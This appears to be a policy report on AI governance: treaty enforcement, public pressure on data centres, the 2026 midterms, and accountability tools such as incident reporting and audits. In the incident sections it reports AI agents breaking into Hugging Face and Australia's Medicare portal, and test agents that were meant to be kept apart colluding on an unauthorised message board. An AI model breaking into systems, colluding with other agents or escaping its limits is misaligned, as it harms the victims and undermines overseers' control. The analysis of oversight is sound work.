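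Measurement is part of the problem. Fariss (2017) argues in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* that monitors have become stricter, which hides real progress. If a country reduced its cases of torture from 100 to 70 a year, but monitors counted 40% of cases at first and 70% later, their total would rise from 40 to 49 and the country would appear to be getting worse. After correcting for changing standards, Fariss found that countries that ratify human rights treaties respect rights more. This is a strong reason to doubt the most pessimistic results, though it does not prove that the treaties caused the improvement.

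Even the optimistic findings are compatible with many violations. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (Powell and Staton, 2009) counts 83% of states as violating the Convention Against Torture in an average year between 1987 and 2004, including 77% of democracies. A treaty can reduce torture without ending it, but a single violation of a treaty against superintelligence might be enough to cause a disaster.

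The studies mostly agree that treaties depend on people who can use them. Simmons's explanation for why treaties have weak effects in stable democracies may not apply to AI, because it assumes that domestic law already protects people. Congress has not yet passed a frontier safety law, so Americans who wanted one would still have a reason to use a treaty.

Simmons argues that having both a treaty and a domestic law gives people more places to challenge the government, in reply to critics who ask why a country that wants to protect rights wouldn't just pass a law. With two other scholars, she found that treaties and constitutional rights were each associated with better protection, and that treaties also worked by influencing what countries wrote into their constitutions. An AI developer's critics might similarly be better off with both a testing law and a treaty that requires it than with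 either one.

### Fire alarms

Organised publics can also help legislators discover violations. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 article by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators check a sample of what agencies do for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the information, legal rights and procedures to complain, and then respond to the complaints.

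McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer responding to complaints about agencies ("fire alarms") to looking for violations themselves ("police patrols"). Patrols take time, much of it spent on conduct that nobody objects to, and a small sample misses most violations. With fire alarms, other people do much of the searching, and a legislator who fixes the problem gets the credit. Congress could therefore be supervising agencies quite well even when it seems to be neglecting its duties.

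The landmine campaign built something similar for a treaty. The ban has no permanent inspectorate, but since 1999 the campaign's researchers have published yearly reports on every country's use, production and stocks of mines. This monitoring works reasonably well because doctors and journalists can often see the injuries mines cause.

Public pressure works less well when victims do not know what harmed them. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was part of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Officials blamed contaminated meat and the KGB confiscated medical records, so residents could not recognise that a treaty violation had harmed them.

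A different problem is that harm spread thinly over many people is hard to trace to its cause. Fallout slightly raised the cancer risk of millions of people, but hardly anyone could show that a particular cancer came from a particular test. The baby teeth in St. Louis mattered because measuring them made an invisible risk concrete enough to worry parents.

Raising the alarm can also be dangerous, and it may achieve little if nobody responds. In 1992 a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, helped to reveal that his country had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, while it was negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The authorities jailed him and tried him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. His warning had little effect abroad. The convention's members did not add Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals until 2019, after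 attackers had used one in the English city of Salisbury.

Relying on complaints works least well when the first harm is irreversible. A city can clean up a polluted river after a complaint, but a regulator cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Secretly training a model may not injure anyone until it is too late, so nobody outside the project would have a reason to complain. Victims notice some AI violations, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke in. But for the most dangerous ones, regulators would need to look for violations themselves or hear from employees before anyone is harmed.

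### When only one side's public can organise

These mechanisms work unevenly when one party to a treaty is a democracy and the other restricts independent organisation. During the Cold War, Western campaigners could march against their own governments' missiles. When a few Soviet citizens founded an independent peace group in Moscow in 1982, the authorities harassed and arrested its members and put one of its founders in a psychiatric hospital. Opponents of the Western movements argued that such campaigns weakened only one side's bargaining position. Putnam's analysis partly supports this argument, because public demand for a treaty widens only the democracy's win-set, the range of agreements it could get approved at home. But a democracy can also use a sceptical legislature to demand better terms. The other side's leader can cite hardliners in the party or the army, though outsiders will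 find it harder to check whether those hardliners exist.

A democracy is also more likely to sign a treaty that its legislature then rejects. A leader who faces no independent legislature or opposition can more easily keep a promise or break it, because fewer people at home can object.

The imbalance is greatest in detecting violations. In the earlier example of two states tempted to race, a penalty of 2 points deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 50%. Suppose inspectors and satellites would catch 40% of violations in either country. In the open country, employees and journalists expose half of the violations that inspection misses, which raises the detection rate to 70%. In the closed country they expose only 5% of the missed violations, which raises it to 43%. The treaty therefore deters only the open country. To deter the closed country too, inspection would have to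 catch more than about 47% of its violations, or the penalty would have to rise above about 2.3 points.

The percentages are invented, and even an open country can keep a major secret. The United States hid its work on the first atomic bomb from nearly all of its citizens and most of Congress. But the example shows why a democracy might demand stricter inspections of its rival than it would need to accept itself, and why the rival would probably call this unfair. A free press may also make the more honest state look worse. If journalists expose ten American violations and nobody can expose twenty Chinese ones, the United States will look like the main offender.

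People can still make some complaints where the state restricts independent groups. China's government has run a hotline for reporting pollution, which helps it catch companies and local officials who disobey it. A similar system might expose a Chinese AI company that was hiding a training run from the government, but it would be very unlikely to expose a run that the government had ordered. The US government would worry most about that second kind of cheating.

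Outside support can help people who cannot safely organise alone, but it works slowly. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding agreement that included promises on human rights. Dissidents in Moscow formed a group to report violations, and supporters abroad publicised its findings. The authorities jailed or exiled most of the members, and the group had to disband in 1982. Many historians think such groups helped to weaken communist rule by the end of the 1980s. Enforcing an AI treaty would require evidence of cheating much sooner than that.

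A free press and independent courts in the United States could give Beijing some confidence that Washington was keeping an AI agreement, but Washington would have no comparable source of confidence about Beijing. In a trust dilemma, this gap could make the agreement fail even if both governments intended to comply. A treaty that relied on whistleblowers and journalists in both countries would in practice check mainly the American side. Verification in China would have to depend more on inspectors, satellites and chip records.

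## What has public pressure changed in AI policy?

Public pressure has so far changed the rules for data centres more than the rules for AI models. In the United States, voters in dozens of towns have restricted data centre construction, and state officials and campaigners have helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. No campaign has yet won a binding limit on frontier AI development, in American law or by treaty.

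Public opinion, the importance voters give an issue, organised action and policy change are separate, and evidence of one is easy to mistake for evidence of another. Most people may dislike AI but vote based on petrol prices. A few thousand committed people may organise and still fail to change a law. A law may also change for reasons that have little to do with the public.

### Opinion moved faster than priorities

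American opinion turned against data centres within a year. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Heatmap poll from September 2025 that found the public evenly split. In August 2026 a Heatmap survey found that 75% opposed data centres in their communities, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The two surveys may have used different questions, but Annenberg polls show the same trend, with opposition rising from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

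People were also uneasy about AI itself. In January 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 39% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 18% were optimistic. In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.

Estimates of how much AI affected people's votes depend on what pollsters ask. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23%) or a "major" factor in it (33%) (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But in an NBC poll in October, 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan put AI last among the issues that drove votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters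 still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

These figures are compatible because a voter can call several factors major but name only one as the most important. About nine in ten voters called the cost of living crucial or major, according to Hindustan Times' *Five takeaways from democrats’ stunning midterm blowout* (2026). Truthdig's *The Straight of Hormuz Midterms* reports that 74% said the same of the war in Iran.

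The 56% also combines different worries. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, the question covered "AI and data centers", while Reason says it covered "AI data centers". If Engadget is right, a farmer worried about his well and a programmer worried about human extinction could have given the same answer.

An issue can decide a close race even if very few voters rank it first. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin moves by two points. But if the people who care most about AI already planned to vote for the same party, that party gains no votes from the issue.

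### Did AI decide the midterms?

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December the Democrats held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They also gained six governorships. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Republicans had long held the governor's office.

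An August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, offers some evidence that opposing data centres helped Democrats. People who opposed data centres were more likely to say they would vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey cannot show whether their opposition came before their preference for Democrats. President Trump championed data centres, so some voters may have turned against them because they already disliked him.

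The economy, the war and Trump could explain the result even if AI had no effect. About four in ten voters said they were voting to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). These causes are also hard to separate. The war raised fuel prices, and Reason argues that anger about data centres fed wider anger about the cost of living, because people expect the centres to raise electricity bills. In the August survey, however, only 10% of respondents mentioned utility costs when they explained in their own words why they opposed data centres, while 28% mentioned the environment.

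Party loyalty limited the effect. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Reason cites an analysis posted on social media which found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Many Republicans had also turned against data centres by then, so the issue may no longer have set the candidates apart. Or Democrats in harder races may have been more likely to run such advertisements.

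AI therefore probably added to a Democratic victory that would have happened without it. But politicians act on what they think voters want, and some had changed course before anyone voted. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he said Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found the state was still issuing some, and that officials shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had said the pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction.

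In Congress, fear of voters has so far produced more proposals than laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, make developers liable for hacking by their agents, or ban superintelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. But some incoming Democratic committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own committees' powers.

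The Democrats' new majorities are also too small to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, including about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The election made an AI safety law more likely, but one strict enough to draw a veto would still need broad Republican support.

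### What the ballot measures changed

The local ballot measures give clearer evidence than the congressional races, because voters were deciding about data centres, not Trump or Iran. Of the 41 contests Mills describes, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have made construction easier. In the remaining contest, the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, voted against a new review requirement for large developments. Press reports that more than 40 restrictions passed are therefore slightly imprecise. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gives a later count of 47 measures, in which voters sided against data centres on 44 and for them on one, with two results still to come.

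Many of the votes were lopsided. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Piqua, also in Ohio, banned data centres and removed three city commissioners from office, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban, which voters can reverse, on the data centres that use the most water. At a panel covered by Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that places passing such measures differed little by party.

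In Ohio, organised action changed policy directly. A statewide coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities draft local measures, and is now collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment that would ban large data centres across the state. But WVXU reports that projects with permits or already under construction will mostly go ahead, and Ohio has more than 200 planned or in progress.

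These restrictions do not make any AI model safer. A company that cannot build in Trenton can build in another town and train the same model there. If enough towns refuse, construction may become slower and more expensive, which could delay some training runs. Companies could also build data centres abroad, although Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that do.

Most opponents do not seem to have had catastrophic risk in mind. In the August survey, 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, fewer than the 15% who mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry that the world seemed to be "spinning faster and less and less in their control". A politician could satisfy many opponents by making data centres pay for their own electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance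 a bill that includes such protections for electricity customers, a much larger majority than any frontier safety bill has attracted.

### Money on both sides

Two groups of political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Both rely largely on money from the technology industry, so neither is an example of public mobilisation.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
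|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI regulation | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Backers include | Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other AI safety advocates | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, many in safe seats |

The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that puts AI groups' spending on House and Senate races at only $79 million. The larger totals may include other costs and state races.

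Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these rates are weak evidence of influence. Suppose a group backs 48 candidates, 36 in safe seats with a 98% chance of winning and 12 in close races with a 50% chance. These odds are invented, but with them the group can expect about 41 wins without spending anything, the same number Leading the Future had.

A group could also have a poor record because it took on harder races. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know how its candidates would have done without the money. Even a contribution that decides a race may have little effect on policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation.

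The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates that this race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries.

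Bores's primary defeat did not show that voters disliked AI regulation, although it looks like a warning to any legislator who regulates AI. Bores had more outside money on his side than against him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

The attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future and a linked group then spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

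Two politicians who helped write state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won in San Francisco, which would almost certainly have elected a Democrat anyway. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won a more competitive district. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he made his record on AI central to his campaign. Their wins bring people who know the subject into Congress and show that writing an AI law need not end a political career. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so the results don't establish that AI decided either race.

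Money may matter more after an election than during it. A group that wants no new law needs only enough allies to block a bill in the House, in the Senate or by presidential veto, while the bill's supporters have to succeed at every stage. Access to a few dozen grateful legislators could therefore help Leading the Future more than it would help Public First.

### The fight over state laws

The same advantage helped opponents of federal preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, as did child safety groups and musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

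Senators felt less strongly than the margin suggests. A compromise between Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had just collapsed, and once the clause was sure to fail, even Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. Few voters knew about the clause, so the opposition was not a mass movement. It succeeded because governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their powers and could reach senators of both parties.

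Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and put some broadband funding at risk for states with such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the prospect of a lawsuit or lost funding can discourage a legislature from passing one.

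The White House also stopped a bill in Utah by direct pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed HB 286, a frontier safety bill much like California's law. It cleared a House committee unanimously. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to what it called an "unfixable bill". The bill died in the Senate.

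Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. Republican voters evidently did not reject him for opposing the White House on AI, although they may have chosen him for other reasons. His win came too late to help HB 286. The White House has less influence over Democratic legislatures, which may help explain why California and New York passed similar laws.

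In June, 203 state lawmakers (including Fiefia) from 42 states signed a letter against a draft federal bill that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Representative Lori Trahan's plan to let stricter state laws survive the FRONTIER Act appeared 16 days after the midterms. The election may have encouraged her, but it also gave her party a majority, so she had less need to compromise with Republicans. So far, defenders of state laws have prevented Congress from overriding those laws, though the White House has stopped at least one new state bill from passing.

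### Campaigns for international limits

Campaigners for limits on AI itself have won over many prominent people but few governments. A month after the "red lines" appeal of September 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including leading AI scientists, Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

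Campaigners have also approached legislators directly. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada had warned of the danger of extinction and called for binding limits. But Britain has not passed a frontier AI law, and of the two countries only Canada signed the non-binding Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

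Protest groups are smaller and more confrontational. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models. Members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither company agreed to stop developing AI. PauseAI had more success with a narrower complaint, made in a letter that embarrassed Google but did not change the law. Sixty British parliamentarians signed the letter, which accused the company of breaking a safety pledge by releasing a model without promptly explaining how it had tested it.

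The closest thing to a legislative result is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, has proposed a similar ban. A year earlier, such ideas appeared mostly in open letters, so campaigners may have helped put them on the agenda. Both proposals concern American law rather than international limits.

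Events may have changed AI policy as much as the campaigns did. The bill and the Call for Control both came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Leaders who had ignored open letters for years might have responded to the attack even if nobody had campaigned. Campaigners may still have influenced the response by having proposals ready, as Leicht advised experts to do.

Polls suggest many people would support international rules. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About three-quarters wanted international laws on AI, and slightly fewer wanted regulation by their own government. In a British YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% favoured banning AI that is smarter than humans. In an American poll for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI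 until it is provably safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

Campaign groups commissioned the British and American polls, and all three asked about principles rather than the terms of a treaty. People can tell a pollster that dangerous AI should be illegal without giving anything up, and they might change their minds if the treaty let Chinese inspectors into American data centres or if they thought China would cheat. Support might also rise after a serious accident. These results are therefore weak evidence that a government would gain by signing a treaty or lose by refusing. Better evidence would require polls that ask about such terms and about whether people would vote against a politician who rejected them.

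## What makes AI accountability measures work after they become law?

An accountability law works if someone outside the company can find out what happened and someone with power then acts on it. In 2026, victims, legislators and journalists got AI companies to explain several serious failures, but the explanations seldom led to a penalty. For example, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, the company apologised and answered questions in parliament, and the government promised a new regulator. No Australian authority is known to have fined or charged OpenAI.

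Legislators have four main ways to get information out of AI companies and to somebody who can use it.

| Measure | What it reveals | Who receives it | Who can act on it | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Failures that the company has noticed | A regulator, and sometimes the victim | The regulator, if it can investigate or stop a model | The company misses the incident, reports late or leaves things out |
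| Independent audits | Whether safety work matches the company's claims | The company, and a regulator if the law says so | The company's managers, a regulator or customers | The company pays the auditor and controls what it sees |
| Whistleblower protection | What the company knows but has not disclosed | A regulator, legislator or journalist | A regulator, court or legislature | Employees fear retaliation, or nobody follows up |
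| Lawsuits and complaints | Internal documents and testimony about a particular harm | A court or regulator, and often the public | A judge or regulator, who can order payment or changes | Victims don't know what harmed them or can't prove it |

### What companies choose to report

A reporting duty gives a regulator facts that only the company has, but the company decides how to describe them. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cruise left key details of the dragging out of its first account to California regulators and revealed them only under outside scrutiny. The state suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, a serious penalty because Cruise could not operate without it. American AI developers generally do not need a permit to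 release a model, so regulators usually have no such permit to suspend.

A company is more likely to report an incident honestly if it thinks somebody else may reveal it. Suppose a report would cost a company $5 million in lost business, and the fine for concealment is $20 million. If the company sees a 10% chance that regulators will find out, concealment costs it $2 million on average, which is less than the cost of reporting. If employees and outside researchers raise that chance to 30%, concealment costs $6 million on average, and reporting is cheaper.

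Incident reports can mislead a regulator even when every developer is honest. Suppose one developer has ten incidents and notices nine, while another has thirty and notices six. The more careful developer will file more reports and look more dangerous. Specialist inspectors therefore need to examine how well each developer monitors its own systems before anyone compares report counts.

### The Medicare breach

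In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and the information it took has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

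| Date in 2026 | What happened | What prompted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | No person ordered the break-in | Nobody notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | A review of past tests and training after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI does not tell Australia for four weeks |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | The company's own decision | The agency confirms the flaw five days later |
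| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | Officials pass the news upwards | Ministers prepare a response |
| By 24 September | The government reveals the breach and orders a review | The prime minister's decision | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, answers questions | A parliamentary inquiry into AI | OpenAI promises to notify victims immediately in future |
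| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations | The review, and political pressure to respond | It promises a regulator and a law |
| 23 November | A minister releases almost 100 pages of messages | A request from Senator Fatima Payman | The public learns of delays inside the government |

OpenAI was not legally required to send its email. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that companies could currently choose whether to notify anyone. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI found the breach only because it was checking its records after the attack on Hugging Face, an American company that noticed the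 intruder and said so publicly. Hugging Face's disclosure therefore did more to inform Australia than any Australian rule did.

About 83 days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI did not know about the breach for roughly the first 54 days, but did for the other 29. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have removed most of those 29 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the time before discovery.

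The government then added its own delays. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, and Services Australia did not look at the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days. OpenAI had an easier way to tell the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company sent its formal notice. The article does not say whether Altman knew about the breach when they met. A reporting law would need to name an office with staff on duty, because otherwise a company could comply by emailing an unmonitored inbox.

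The hearing partly fits Bovens's definition of accountability, since OpenAI had to explain itself to legislators who could question it and pass judgement. But Altman declined to appear, and a parliament has little practical power over a witness in another country. The main harm to OpenAI was to its reputation, and Kwon tried to limit that harm by apologising.

OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment for this breach. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, although ABC News calls this unclear. Computer crime laws usually require that a person knew the access was unauthorised or intended it to be, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break in.

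The review therefore proposed that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery. If someone working for a company pays a bribe for its benefit, the company is guilty unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to show that its directors knew. Under an AI version, courts would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough instead of what it intended, and they would need specialists to do this.

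Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out that the published recommendation only asks the government to "consider" mandatory incident reporting, although some headlines and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia would require it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Until Parliament passes it, a developer that discovers a similar breach may still be able to choose whether to tell the government.

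American law would probably not have filled the gap. California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or make a catastrophe more likely, and companies report to a California office that has no evident duty to warn a foreign government. Governments could agree to pass such warnings to each other without limiting AI development.

### How Hugging Face compares

Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, a few days after it happened. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, so both companies knew the main facts within about ten days. In the Medicare case, neither Services Australia nor OpenAI knew anything for almost two months, and Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI.

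On 26 August OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research published reports on what the agents had done. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which the test was supposed to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but it could not have learned these details from its own systems because the evidence was in OpenAI's records. No American law gave METR a right to see those records.

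In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of the breach. Reuters reported at the end of that month that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the commission had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which suggests that the breach did not prompt its inquiry. Neither inquiry is publicly known to have led to a penalty. OpenAI paused some of its model training for two weeks in August, but it did so voluntarily and could decide when to resume.

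### What auditors can see

An audit can find problems before a victim does. Kun describes seven stages of AI auditing, which other researchers identified from interviews and a review of 435 auditing tools. Auditors identify the system and the harm it might do, then choose the standards to judge it by. They collect information through access the company provides or by observing the system from outside. They then measure how well the system performs, explain the results in terms a wide audience can understand, and press for change.

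How auditors collect information largely determines what they can find. Anyone can ask a public chatbot thousands of questions and publish the dangerous answers. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal system, without the safeguards public models usually have, so an outside tester could not have examined it. For systems like this, auditors need access to the company's records, its unreleased models and the staff who run them.

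Even then, they may struggle to interpret what they find. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that models are getting harder to oversee as they become more powerful, partly because their behaviour is harder to explain. Her organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. But a regulator would learn little from auditors who lacked the expertise to interpret how models behave.

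Access also does not guarantee independence. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved those accounts for years. A company lawyer gave documents to the *Financial Times*, which began publishing evidence of fraud in 2019, and Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. The auditors and officials had far more legal access than the reporters. An AI auditor that depends on a few developers for its income would have similar reasons not to investigate thoroughly. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and billing the developer for the audit.

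A company might also give an auditor everything and then remove parts of the report before publication. Some redactions protect the public, for example by hiding how a model helped to design a pathogen, but others may protect only the company. Readers can't tell which kind they are looking at, and can't check any conclusion that depends on the missing evidence. A law could require the full report to go to a regulator and require the auditor to state publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's view of the risk.

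Somebody also has to act on what the auditor finds. Kun's model of accountability ends with changes to the AI system, because the purpose of questioning and punishing a developer is to get safer behaviour later. If an auditor reports that a company can't reliably detect escaped agents and the company ignores the report, the audit has cost money without changing anything. The voluntary White House accord doesn't rule this out.

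### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal problems that no auditor thought to ask about. For instance, members of OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach from 12 August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September. A message from one of those employees, protected by whistleblower law, could have alerted the government weeks earlier.

SB 53 would probably not have protected an employee who reported the minor breach of a foreign statistics portal. The law mainly covers staff who work on catastrophic risks, and protects them when they report such risks, or violations of SB 53, to American authorities or within the company. The breach does not fit either category well. A broader law could also cover contractors and protect reports to the authorities of any country where an AI system did damage. But it would have to exclude trade secrets and weapons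 information unrelated to the complaint.

Companies can also deter staff from speaking out before any retaliation takes place. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week. Public embarrassment worked quickly because the terms were easy to drop and the company wanted to keep hiring.

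Employees have less influence when a company has more to lose. Pi and colleagues contrast two protests at Google. Staff opposition led the company to end its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Opposition did not end Project Nimbus, a cloud computing deal with the Israeli government, because the contract prevented Google from withdrawing its services. Whistleblower protection keeps employees from losing their jobs for telling the truth, but it does not oblige anyone to act on their demands.

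### Suing and complaining

A lawsuit gives victims the power to demand evidence themselves, which the other measures usually do not. Once a case gets far enough, each side can ask the court to make the other hand over documents. Pi and colleagues studied how organisations respond to lawsuits and to other challenges, such as complaints, protests and regulators' investigations.

The researchers began with 87 possible cases, after removing duplicates, from a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and news reports. They kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when further ones revealed nothing new, which left 43. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They found disagreements or missing evidence in 12 cases, which the three settled together. The sample was not random,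 so the results cannot show how often challenges succeed. The cases also had to be public, which leaves out people who gave up quietly.

Organisations resisted in six ways:

- **They denied responsibility.** Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.
- **They denied or played down the harm.** Officials in Arkansas stressed that an algorithm had given some disabled people more hours of home care, while it cut the hours of nearly half.
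- **They tried to block the challenge.** The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York, and lost.
- **They defended the technology.** The British government called an algorithm for grading school exams "robust" shortly before abandoning it.
- **They withheld information.** The state of Idaho said that its formula for setting disability benefits was a trade secret.
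- **They conceded slowly or partially.** Amazon appealed against a fine and continued the disputed practice in the meantime.

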